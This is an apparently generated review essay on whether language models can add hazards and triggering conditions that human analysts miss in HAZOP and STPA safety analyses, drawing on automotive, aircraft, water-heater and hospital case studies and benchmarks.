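# Language models as generators of hazards and triggering conditions that human analysts missed

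## Hazard lists, triggering conditions and what it means to miss one

Before a system goes into use, safety engineers list the ways it could cause harm, a process called hazard analysis. Designers write requirements and testers build tests from this list. A hazard missing from it gets neither, and engineers may first learn of it from an accident. Since 2023, researchers have tried to extend such lists with large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and answer written questions in prose. Getting a longer list this way is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the added items cover more of what can really go wrong or mostly repeat what the engineers already had.

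### How five hazards got onto a list

Automated lane centring is a convenient first example because a detailed analysis of it is public. A camera finds the lane markings, and a control module calculates the car's position relative to its intended path and sends a correction to the steering system. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) analysed a generic version for the US road safety regulator. They listed 24 functions of the system, such as detecting the left lane marking or calculating the steering torque that brings the car back to its path. They then applied seven prompts to each function: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked. For the torque calculation, "incorrect direction" means that the module calculates the right amount of torque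 but sends it clockwise instead of anticlockwise, so the car steers out of its lane.

Twenty-four functions and seven prompts make 168 pairs. Some pairs can be read in several ways and others make no sense, so the analysts identified 153 malfunctions. They judged that 113 could lead to a hazard, including none of the six malfunctions of the "store data" function. After merging these results with a second analysis that used a different method, they had five vehicle-level hazards: too little steering correction, too much steering correction, unexpected loss of the function, a muddled handover between driver and system, and interference with other vehicle systems.

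Becker and colleagues do not present the 153 malfunctions as exhaustive. They note that the number depends on how the analyst defines the functions, reads the prompts and uses judgement. They also deliberately left out a large area. The standard they followed covers malfunctioning electronics, so their analysis excludes cases such as a camera that works perfectly but cannot make out the lane markings in poor light. They state this limit and call for a separate analysis of such cases. The five hazards and their 113 causes are therefore not a full account of how lane centring can hurt people.

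### HAZOP: deviations from what the designer intended

The prompts come from HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, which dates from the chemical industry of the 1970s. Primatech, a consultancy, calls it the most common process hazard analysis method in the world in its white paper *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018). A team divides the plant into sections, or nodes, such as a pipe or a vessel. For each section it picks a parameter (flow, pressure, temperature) and combines it with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to name a deviation. A University of Idaho table of common combinations lists high, low, no and reverse flow, but only high and low temperature. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, checks whether the existing protections are good enough, and proposes a change where they are not. For example, if the pump feeding a reactor stops, the flow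 may reverse and carry the reactor's contents back into the feed tank, so the team checks for a non-return valve.

Engineers have also used the method far outside chemistry. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) applied it to an underwater robot that finds its dock by camera, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They combined the guideword "no" with the attribute "action" to describe a failure in which the robot does nothing while the current pushes it off course. They listed missing sensor data as one possible cause and a second, acoustic guidance system as one remedy.

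HAZOP assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design intent. If the design intent is itself flawed, a team can apply every guideword to every section and find nothing wrong.

### STPA: unsafe commands from working parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, grew out of accidents of that kind. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but the software requirements did not include it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had failed.

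STPA has four steps, and the automatic wheel brakes of an aircraft can illustrate all of them. Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that can lead there, such as insufficient deceleration on landing. A hazard, in this vocabulary, is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Next they draw the control structure, with the flight crew above the brake controller and the brake controller above the brakes, commands running down and feedback running up. In the third step they go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. An unsafe control action can take four forms:

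- The command is absent: the controller does not brake during the landing roll.
- The command causes the hazard by its presence: the controller brakes during a normal take-off.
- The timing is wrong: the controller starts braking too late after touchdown.
- The duration is wrong: the controller stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

The last step is to explain how each of these could happen. For example, the controller may get no sign that the aircraft has landed. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a very wet runway where the wheels slid over the water, the software did not register the touchdown, and the pilots could not activate the thrust reversers to slow the aircraft.

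The handbook's description of the four forms as "provably complete" applies only to the headings of a table. The analyst still has to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe, and there is no proof that those are complete. In the lane-centring study, Becker and colleagues used two variables to describe the situation for the command that shifts the car sideways: whether another vehicle system was also asking for a sideways shift (four possible states), and whether the shift would bring the car nearer its path or further from it (two states). That makes eight situations, and with six guidewords instead of the usual four, a complete table for this one command has 48 cells. An analyst could fill in every cell correctly and still overlook a danger that depends on ice, because road surface condition is not one of the variables.

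Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) raise a related objection in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They argue that STPA contributes little to finding hazards in the first place, since its first step is to write down the hazards the analyst already has in mind. They tried the method on a driverless vehicle with a single hazard, getting too close to a pedestrian. From it they derived two dangerous behaviours, failing to stop for someone in the vehicle's lane and swerving out of the lane towards someone nearby. If an analyst forgets a behaviour at this point, the analysis also omits every unsafe control action that could cause it.

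The objection is a good one but needs some qualification. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to add a hazard whenever they find an unsafe command that fits none on the list. In the lane-centring study, STPA found a hazard that HAZOP had not listed separately, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering the car. The analysts later grouped it under the muddled handover. So analysts using STPA can fill some gaps in the starting list if they consider the command and situation that would expose them. The fourth step, building scenarios, has gaps too. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check them for completeness, which they presumably could not do well before.

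### HARA: rating what is on the list

Car makers who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard used in the lane-centring study, assess hazards through a hazard analysis and risk assessment, or HARA. They rate each hazard, in each driving situation, for severity (how bad the harm would be), exposure (how likely the situation is) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the harm). Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The five lane-centring hazards were rated between B and D for cars whose driver stays engaged, and all were rated D where the driver might not be paying attention or the car drives itself. Engineers then set a safety goal for each rated hazard and derive requirements for the parts from it. Manufacturers can use the ratings to decide where to spend their effort,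 but the ratings cover only hazards that someone has already found.

### SOTIF: harm from a system that works as designed

Poor light, which Becker and colleagues set aside, falls under a newer standard, ISO 21448 (2022). It deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm caused by the limits of a system in working order. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known safe scenarios need little further work, and developers can test known hazardous ones and redesign the system to cope with them. Unknown safe scenarios do no harm. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the difficult area, and the one that machine-written lists would have to reduce. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, describe the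 aim as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

A hazardous scenario of this kind starts with a triggering condition, which is something about the scenario that exposes a limitation of the system and so causes hazardous behaviour. Conrad and Schildbach give the example of a car that keeps its distance using a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. If there is a slower car ahead in the same lane on a curve, the radar detects it late, the system brakes late, and the cars collide. The slower car on the curve is the triggering condition, the narrow field of view is the limitation, and the late braking is the hazardous behaviour. The limitation can also be in the specification, for instance when a highway driving system encounters an uncommon road sign that its designers never included.

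Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked through such chains for a mobile robot with laser sensors and an emergency brake. The robot brakes when an obstacle comes closer than a minimum distance d:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

Here v is the speed, ρ the response time, a the greatest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. With their values (50 km/h, 1 second, 2 m/s² and 5 m/s²), the distance is about 40 metres. Heavy rain wets the asphalt and weakens the braking. If b fell to 2.5 m/s², a figure invented for illustration, the formula would give about 65 metres, but the robot would still start braking at 40 metres and hit the obstacle. Heavy snow led to the same hazard by shortening the range of the sensors. Heavy fog led to the opposite hazard, unnecessary braking,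 because the sensors could mistake fog particles for an object.

They found these conditions by working down a tree of categories, from environment to weather, then to rain, snow or fog, and then to light, medium or heavy. In the first round they added only one condition at a time to an otherwise dry and clear road, which makes it easier to see what caused a problem. However, a danger that needs two conditions together, such as fog and a slippery surface, would not show up in that round.

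A fatal crash shows what a missed condition can look like in practice. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had radar, laser sensors and a camera, but its software could not reliably classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and it predicted her path wrongly. It recognised a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to brake safely. "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians," the US accident investigators wrote, as quoted in WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). The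 documents containing that sentence did not yet assign a cause (Fortune, 2019), and a human operator was supervising the car, so the design gap is only part of the explanation.

An engineer could list hitting a pedestrian, about the most obvious hazard a car has, and still leave out the condition that mattered here, a person crossing where there is no crosswalk. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping system-level hazards to about seven to ten, and a list that short and general seldom contains surprises. Most of what analysts miss is probably at lower levels, among unsafe commands, causes and triggering conditions. Two lists can include all the same hazards but share few of the conditions that lead to them, so anyone comparing lists has to state which level they are counting.

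### Safe within stated conditions

Developers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. Conrad and Schildbach begin with an ODD for German motorways. It specifies asphalt or concrete, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, speeds up to 130 km/h, no pedestrians or bicycles, and vehicles that all drive forward. Within such limits, a developer can collect evidence and argue that the system is acceptably safe because the risk is low for every condition on a list. The risk can be low for every listed condition even if the list omits a driver who reverses along the hard shoulder after missing an exit, or one who gets out of a broken-down car and walks. Both happen on real motorways even though the ODD excludes them, and tests without them provide no evidence about what the car would do.

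Staying inside the ODD does not guarantee safety either. Conrad and Schildbach's motorway includes curves and slower traffic, so the radar failure described above can happen even when the vehicle stays within every stated limit. Developers test a sample of the conditions that an ODD allows, and they choose it from the conditions they have thought of.

A hazard list made for one type of system also tends to be incomplete for another. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* found that automated city buses share many basic hazards with other vehicles but have additional ones because of the way buses operate. An analyst who reused a list made for cars would have identified most of the hazards but missed those specific to buses. A language model trained on a lot of text about cars and little about buses might miss them too.

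### Four ways to put a language model to work

The simplest way to use a language model in a hazard analysis is to name the system and the method and ask for a list. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT, giving it little more than "AEB System" (automatic emergency braking) and "STPA Method". They compared this approach with schemes in which analysts and the model exchanged messages repeatedly.

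An engineer can also send a separate query for each combination of guideword and function. For lane centring that would mean 168 queries, and the model would fill in the worksheet cell by cell. This guards against a short, cursory answer, but any gaps in the worksheet's functions and guidewords remain. A third way is retrieval, in which software searches the design documents, standards or accident reports for relevant passages and places them before the question, so that the answer can draw on details of the system at hand. The model is then more likely to account for this particular car's narrow radar, but it may still miss a condition that none of the documents mention. Finally, several copies of a model, or several different models, can act as agents with separate jobs, such as drafting hazards, criticising the draft and merging duplicates. Copies of a single model may well miss the same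 hazards.

Qi and colleagues use a diagram with four quadrants to explain why a language model might find hazards that analysts missed. The diagram sorts risks by whether the safety analysts know of them and whether they fall within the general knowledge a model draws from very large amounts of text. Common hazards fall into both groups. Some risks are new or so specific to one application that only the analysts know of them. Others are well documented in standards or academic papers but overlooked by the people analysing a particular system, and Qi and colleagues expect the model to help with these. The last quadrant contains the risks missing from both sources, and combining the analysts' list with the model's should leave fewer risks there than either list alone.

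The argument is sensible and rather modest. It has the model remind analysts of things already in print, which is useful because people under time pressure forget them. But the diagram doesn't show how large each quadrant is. If analysts and models both tend to come up with the hazards that people write about most, the quadrant of risks known only to the model could be nearly empty. A hazard may also appear many times in a model's training text and still be missing from its answer, just as an engineer may know of a hazard and not mention it in a meeting.

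### Counting what a second list adds

Three measures help distinguish the possibilities. Validity is the share of a model's suggestions that experts accept as real or tests confirm. Coverage is the share of all real hazards, listed or not, that a list contains. Added coverage is the share of all real hazards that the model finds and the human team missed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system has exactly 100 real hazards, although in practice the total would be unknown. A team finds 80 of them and a model finds 60. If their misses are independent, a hazard the team missed is no harder for the model than any other, so the model finds 60% of each group: 48 of the team's 80 and 12 of the 20 the team missed. If their misses are related, because models tend to miss the same hazards people do, the model might find 57 of the team's 80 and only 3 of the other 20.

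| | Independent misses | Related misses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 48 | 57 |
| Found by the team only | 32 | 23 |
| Found by the model only | 12 | 3 |
| Found by neither | 8 | 17 |
| Agreement with the team's list | 60% | 71% |
| Added coverage | 12 points | 3 points |
| Coverage of both lists together | 92% | 83% |

The model finds 60 real hazards in both columns. In the right-hand column it agrees with more of the team's list, 71% instead of 60%, but finds only 3 of the hazards the team missed instead of 12. Because the team finds 80 hazards and the model finds 60, each additional hazard they share means one fewer that the model adds. The model's agreement with the team's list could range from 50%, if it found all 20 hazards the team missed, to 75%, if it found none of them.

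Many studies score a model against a reference list that experts wrote, but here that method gives the less useful case the higher score on two measures. In that case, the model reproduces a larger share of the experts' items, and a larger share of the model's own items appear on the experts' list (57 of 60, or 95%, against 48 of 60, or 80%). A marker who treats anything outside the reference list as an error would count the 12 new hazards in the more useful case as mistakes, although all 60 items are real and the model's validity is 100% in both columns.

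High agreement is not necessarily a bad sign. A stronger model that found 90 of the 100 hazards, with independent misses, would match 72 of the team's 80 and add 18. Its agreement would be 90%, and its added coverage would be higher than in either column of the table. A model that matched the same 72 and added nothing would also have 90% agreement. Telling the two apart requires checking how many hazards each found that the team missed and that other evidence, such as a later accident or a second team's work, shows to be real.

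## Case studies that set a model's STPA beside an expert's

Researchers could find out what a model adds to a team's hazard list by having the team and the model analyse the same system separately and then comparing the two lists. The first studies of language models and STPA came close to this. In some, experts marked the model's answers but wrote no list of their own. In others, researchers compared the answers with someone else's published analysis, sometimes after helping the model. The marks run from very poor to nearly perfect, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

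### Seventy-eight questions about a water heater

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, deliberately chose a system that people describe in everyday words. A controller turns a heating element on and off to keep the water in a tank at a set temperature, and a thermometer sends its readings to the controller. Two more complex versions add valves on the inflow and outflow and another feedback loop, such as a heat exchanger. They described each version to ChatGPT (the release of 9 January 2023, running GPT-3) in short template sentences. They asked about one command, one guideword and one dangerous event at a time, for example whether sending the heating signal too early could bring the outflowing water above 90 °C.

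They asked 78 such questions and kept the first answer to each. Both of them had experience with STPA, and they labelled every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Fifty answers (64%) contained something useful and 46 (59%) contained an error. Errors took up more of the text as the system grew:

| Version | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with an error | Share of words marked incorrect |
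|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 | 11% |
| Middle | 28 | 20 | 14 | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 | 36% |

One question about the most complex version was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but one of its reasons was that the valve does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. This is false, because cold water flowing in cools the tank. An analyst who accepted that reason could wrongly conclude that keeping the valve shut while the heater runs could not overheat the water.

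The descriptions also included the sentence "There are no more dangerous events." The researchers added it because, in preliminary runs without it, ChatGPT described other dangers, such as the water in the tank freezing. This suited their purpose, since they wanted answers about the dangers they had named. But anyone interested in coverage would want to know about those other dangers, and the grades don't assess them.

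Freezing is hard to grade. The description of the simplest heater puts the surroundings above 0 °C and the incoming water between 5 and 60 °C. The tank cannot freeze under those assumptions, so a strict marker would call the suggestion an error. Yet a customer may install the heater in an unheated shed, and an engineer who reads "freezing" may check whether the assumption will hold. Diemert and Weber hoped for this kind of benefit, arguing that an answer which looks wrong can point to something the description left unstated. They also report that checking ChatGPT's reasons often led them to ideas that the answers did not contain. Their word counts leave those ideas out, so the method may be more useful than those counts show. However, two experienced analysts might have had the same ideas by going through the table without ChatGPT.

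In this experiment, people supplied the dangerous events, the commands and the guidewords, and GPT-3 judged the cells of a table that experts had already drawn up. The experiment therefore measures the validity of GPT-3's judgments, but not whether it could add to the experts' coverage.

### Fifty scenarios for an aircraft brake

Two years later, GPT-4o got far better ratings on the same three labels. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) analyzed the aircraft wheel brakes from Leveson and Thomas's handbook. They gave the model a picture of the control structure, lists of losses and hazards, and a few worked examples. They asked for 50 unsafe control actions in one request and, in another, for 50 loss scenarios, which explain how an accident could happen. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the 50 unsafe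 control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 incorrect. They rated 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful and none incorrect.

The second result overstates GPT-4o's performance. The researchers copied the prompt's hazards from an entire chapter of the handbook, so the list included a satellite that cannot collect scientific data and a nuclear power plant that releases dangerous materials. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 scenarios to hazards from outside the brake example, including "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection." The annotators rated all 22 correct and useful, although the paper defines anything unrelated to the system or its environment as incorrect.

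Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the rating by pointing out that STPA allows a scenario to lead to a hazard without an unsafe command in between. But the hazard still has to belong to the system under study, and an engineer responsible for wheel brakes can do nothing about a satellite's radio. Counting the 22 as errors leaves 27 good scenarios out of 50, or 54%. That figure may still be too high, because some of the 27, such as the structural failure of a wing, also have little to do with brakes.

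The 78% for unsafe control actions is easier to believe, since each one has to name a command in the diagram, but the suggestions may not be original. The handbook is public, and the researchers acknowledge that its examples may have been in the model's training text. One of those examples is braking during a normal take-off, and GPT-4o's second suggestion was braking during the take-off roll. The researchers judged the output largely new compared with the examples in their prompt, which is a much easier test than whether a competent analyst would have left the items out.

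A smaller experiment in the same paper did find links that experts had missed. The researchers took 75 pairs of hazards and losses from five examples in the handbook's appendix and asked the model whether each hazard could lead to the paired loss. For a radiotherapy machine, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook, so its precision was 50%. When the researchers checked the apparent mistakes, they found that the handbook's examples had left out several valid links, which lowered the model's measured precision. For example, the handbook lists unnecessary radiation exposure of a nonpatient as a hazard and physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment as a loss, but does not connect them. A missing link is less serious than a missing hazard, because the handbook already listed both the hazard and the loss.

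Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas had tested GPT-4 in between, in *Hazard Analysis in the Era of AI* (2024). According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, that study gave the model one command per prompt and got one item back each time, and about half of the output was correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues think that working command by command kept the model from considering the whole system, and that a picture of the control structure solves this. The picture may well help, but they changed the model and the markers as well as the prompt, so nobody can tell from the two scores how much the picture contributed.

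### Did ChatGPT find everything the experts found?

Qi and colleagues compared the model's STPA with two human analyses from the literature, one of automatic emergency braking and one of a system that adjusts electricity consumption when prices change or the grid is short of power. The grading studies had no human analysis to compare with. Qi and colleagues published the journal version in March 2025, but the paper first appeared in 2023, so the model is older than the journal date suggests. Raeisdanaei and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4.

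The researchers used ChatGPT in three ways. In the first, they asked for a complete STPA in a single request. In the second, they went through the method one step at a time, but the experts accepted each answer without examining it. In the third, the experts revised each answer using their own knowledge before moving to the next step. The single request produced some unsafe control actions that the published analyses lacked, but missed some that they contained. According to the paper, both stepwise schemes produced everything in the published analyses and more. The researchers conclude that experts working closely with ChatGPT may do better than experts alone.

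The transcripts in the paper's appendix make it possible to test this for braking. The comparison covers a single command, for which the published analysis lists just four unsafe control actions, one for each of STPA's standard forms. The table follows the researchers' own matching:

| Published item | Single request | Stepwise, answers accepted | Stepwise, answers revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No brake command | Matched | No match given | Absent from ChatGPT's answer, added by the experts |
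| Braking with no collision risk | Missed | Matched | Matched |
| Braking too late | Matched, with some doubt | Matched | Matched |
| Braking too long or too short | Missed | Matched | Matched to "inappropriate braking force" |

In the second scheme, the researchers matched three of the four items, so by their own account ChatGPT's list was not a superset. The unmatched item, an emergency brake that never receives the command to brake, is the most basic failure such a system can have. A lenient reader might count ChatGPT's mention of braking with too little force as covering it. The match in the last row already requires the same leniency, because ChatGPT's answer mentions too much and too little force but not how long the brakes stay on.

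In the third scheme, the experts' revised list begins with "braking failure", which they added because it was missing from ChatGPT's five suggestions for that step. But the revised list has no item about braking for too long, although ChatGPT had suggested that the brakes might fail to disengage after the danger has passed.

The researchers could have matched the items differently. For the single request, they counted "incorrect classification of the obstacle" as a case of no brake command, but in the third scheme they counted a nearly identical suggestion as braking with no collision risk. Both readings are reasonable, since a car that mistakes one object for another may brake needlessly or not at all. If they had used the second reading throughout, the single request would have matched three items out of four and tied with the stepwise scheme instead of scoring below it.

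Some of the model's items are new only in that the published list omits them. For example, ChatGPT suggested braking too hard, which is not among the four published unsafe control actions. But the same published analysis includes excessive braking among its hazards, one level up, so the human analysts clearly knew about it.

The electricity example offers better candidates. When the experts accepted its answers as given, ChatGPT listed twelve ways in which the response to excess demand could be unsafe. The researchers found that five broadly agreed with the published analysis and that the original team should have considered three others: conflicting commands from two controllers, instability caused by fluctuating prices, and unauthorised commands. An intruder who can switch off a whole district's load is a serious threat, and none of the six published items for this command mentions one.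 However, those six items are only part of a longer analysis, which might well cover a conflict between controllers under a different command.

The third scheme provides much less evidence about ChatGPT in this case. The experts replaced ChatGPT's sketch of the control structure with a detailed description of their own, and their revised list includes an item worded exactly as in the published analysis: "DRM does not provide capacity limits when these have been modified". (DRM is the part of the system that manages demand.) They evidently had the published answers at hand, so their list would contain the published items whatever the model suggested.

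### Prompts that trade quantity for accuracy

The more careful part of the same study compares ways of wording prompts. For 38 commands in the electricity system, Qi and colleagues asked ChatGPT for unsafe control actions in three ways: with a plain question, with general advice on prompting (give the model a role, ask for specific answers, forbid repetition), and with a template built for STPA. In the template, they named the sender, the command and the receiver, and asked for all the standard forms of unsafe command, along with the context and the resulting hazard.

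The template gave the most accurate answers, with a share of correct items about 9 percentage points higher than the plain question and 6 points higher than the general advice. But it also yielded on average 1.5 fewer correct items per command than the general advice, a barely significant difference (p = 0.04). The researchers suspect that tighter instructions make the output more conservative. If so, the template is better for an engineer who wants fewer bad suggestions to read through, while one who is looking for gaps should probably use the general advice and accept more bad suggestions. The extra correct items could still all be ones the team already has.

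They also varied the detail of the control diagram and found no significant effect on the number or share of correct items. The evidence is weak because the simplest diagrams contained only five commands in total, and the results can't rule out a difference of two correct items per command in either direction. The finding seems to contradict the water-heater study, where errors grew with complexity, but that study measured the share of wrong words rather than wrong items.

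Chance also affected the results. The researchers asked ChatGPT the same question about the hazards of emergency braking in two of the schemes. The first answer mentioned poor performance at high speed and in low light. The second omitted both but mentioned slowing down too abruptly. Because a condition missing from one answer can appear in the next, a comparison based on a single run probably understates what a model can produce. Pooling the answers from ten runs would give a longer list, but someone would have to remove more duplicates and errors.

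### Two hazards in two hours

John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, reached a much harsher verdict. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), he describes giving the handbook to the newest ChatGPT of the time and asking for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Its first answer listed hazards such as a malfunction of the thermal control system. In STPA, such a malfunction is a possible cause of a hazard, and the hazard itself must be a state of the whole satellite. Asked to try again in the correct form, ChatGPT listed an onboard processor that fails to carry out commands and stated in its reply that the new list followed the guidelines.

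It took 22 prompts and about two hours to arrive at two acceptable hazards. Thomas compares them with three from earlier human analyses:

- The satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions.
- It enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit or flight path.
- It cannot collect or return its mission data.

He marks some of the expert analysis as missed in every round and some as captured only after coaching. ChatGPT's final set has two hazards and the expert list has three, so ChatGPT apparently never found at least one of them. He estimates that a person new to the method would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part and 10 to 20 minutes to do it, with one to three rounds of comments from an expert. These are typical figures from teaching, not times from a parallel trial. The session also covers only one system and uses simple prompts, and its only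 judge helped write the rules.

The strictness matters when comparing this result with the others. Qi and colleagues accepted "failure of the sensor to detect an obstacle" as an unsafe control action equivalent to a missing brake command, whereas Thomas would presumably have rejected it as a component failure. A thermal malfunction is a real danger to a satellite however it is classified. But a satellite can also expose people on the ground to harmful emissions with every component working to specification, much as the Mars Polar Lander crashed with no part broken. Analysts who build on a list of broken components may never consider such a case.

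Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a related method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), on their own. FRAM maps everyday work as a set of linked functions and examines how variation in one affects the others. ChatGPT gave fuller answers and kept better to the requested format. Neither model applied systems thinking. They also didn't follow up on their earlier outputs, which is a serious fault in a method where each step builds on the one before.

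Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, used Google Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, to analyse emergency CT scans in an English hospital. Bard's examples of what might vary were mostly errors, misunderstandings and departures from protocol, and less often the trade-offs that staff make when everyone is doing the job properly. For example, a radiologist may finish a complicated report before looking at new scan requests, and an urgent patient may wait longer even though nobody has made a mistake. Methods like FRAM and STPA exist largely to find such dangers, so this weakness matters. All three studies are small, and none tested a model from 2026.

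Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, applied a modified STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They used GPT-4o to list 20 groups that might have a stake in the app, 145 losses those groups could suffer and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then merged the hazards into 50, with the model's help and some human supervision. Thomas got two hazards in two hours, but the gap has more to do with Hong et al.'s looser standard for accepting a hazard than with progress between the models. For example, one of the 50 is that the system lacks a central dashboard, which is more a missing remedy than a dangerous state.

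Hong and colleagues report that they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the analysis. One example they give is that the app may recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. Developers should know about these risks in advance, but a safety analyst or a park ranger would probably have mentioned them within minutes. With no expert list to compare against, the example shows that GPT-4o can usefully help software developers who have no safety training, but not that it can find hazards specialists miss.

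### Why the results differ

Newer models probably account for some of the improvement from 2023 to 2025, but we can't tell how much because no two of these studies gave different generations of model the same test. Markers graded the words in GPT-3's answers to yes-or-no questions about a heater, but the items in GPT-4o's lists about a brake. The newest model tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Current systems are far more capable and may no longer fail to follow the handbook's definition of a hazard. Whether they find more of what experts overlook is also unknown, since none of these experiments measured that well even for the older models.

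Work from 2026 has begun to address other questions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, applies STPA to a tool that does STPA. The closest design to what is needed uses failure mode and effects analysis, a related method in which a team lists the ways each step or part can fail. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) supplemented the experts' own analysis by using four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for new failure modes in the workflow of a radiotherapy planning system. Their study focuses on added coverage, whereas the STPA studies mostly focus on agreement or correctness.

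The expert baseline can affect a result as much as the model does. A list of four published items for one command is easy to match or exceed. Against an exhaustive list of several hundred, the same output would look incomplete, and many of its "new" findings would be ones the experts already had. Thomas's list of three hazards is equally short, but he required the model to follow the method's exact form, and it failed. The success rates in these papers are hard to interpret without knowing how long the reference list was and how freely the markers matched items to it.

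The person using the model can also contribute to the analysis. In the CT study, Bard's first answer listed eight functions, from requesting the scan to reporting on it, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. A researcher who knew the pathway pointed out the gap, and Bard added three functions: requesting a transfer, assigning a porter and transporting the patient. The final list of eleven looks complete and doesn't show that a human noticed the missing step. Sujan and colleagues were exploring how analysts might use such tools rather than scoring them, so for their purpose this was a success. Thomas similarly found that ChatGPT fixed only the mistakes he explicitly pointed out.

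If an expert has to spot a gap before the model can fill it, the model has helped with writing but hasn't found something the expert missed. To separate the model's contribution from the expert's, a study would have to keep the model's unprompted output apart from everything that followed a correction. It would also need a group of experts who spend the same extra hours on the analysis without a model. Qi and colleagues had no such group, so some or all of the improvement they saw may have come from experts taking a second look.

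## HAZOP and automotive benchmarks scored against expert worksheets

In a case study, one person works with a model on one system and can steer the result. Benchmarks reduce that influence because researchers fix the prompts, give several models the same task and score every output the same way, usually against a worksheet experts have already written. The scores are easier to compare than the verdicts in the STPA studies, but they depend heavily on how the researchers decide whether a model's row matches an expert's.

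### When two rows count as the same

A HAZOP row typically names a deviation, a cause, a consequence and safeguards. Suppose experts wrote 40 rows and a model wrote 50, and 30 of the model's rows each match a different expert row. The model's precision is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 67% here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

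Models and experts seldom use the same words, so matching their hazards takes some judgement. The easiest way is to have software compare the texts, either by counting shared words or by turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the lists are. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) tests whether generated accidents are realistic by measuring how similar their text is to events from a voluntary reporting scheme. The paper calls this measure conservative, because an accident can be plausible without resembling an earlier one, and suggests expert ratings to catch such cases. The scheme also receives few reports of catastrophes, since people report hazards that they noticed and survived.

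Experts who rate each row can accept one that matches nothing on the reference list, but their time is expensive, so many researchers use a second language model as the judge. In *ChEmREF* (2025), a benchmark of advice for chemical emergencies, GPT-4o compares each answer with an official response guide. It is told to accept accurate extra information and to mark an answer down only for errors and significant omissions. This is fairer than counting every addition as a mistake. But an answer that only repeats the guide can get the top mark, so a model gains nothing by mentioning a danger that the guide leaves out.

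### Similar worksheets with few valid scenarios

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's pipes, vessels and controls. The models produced worksheets dozens of pages long. All four models' worksheets had F1 similarity scores above 86% against a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in meaning.

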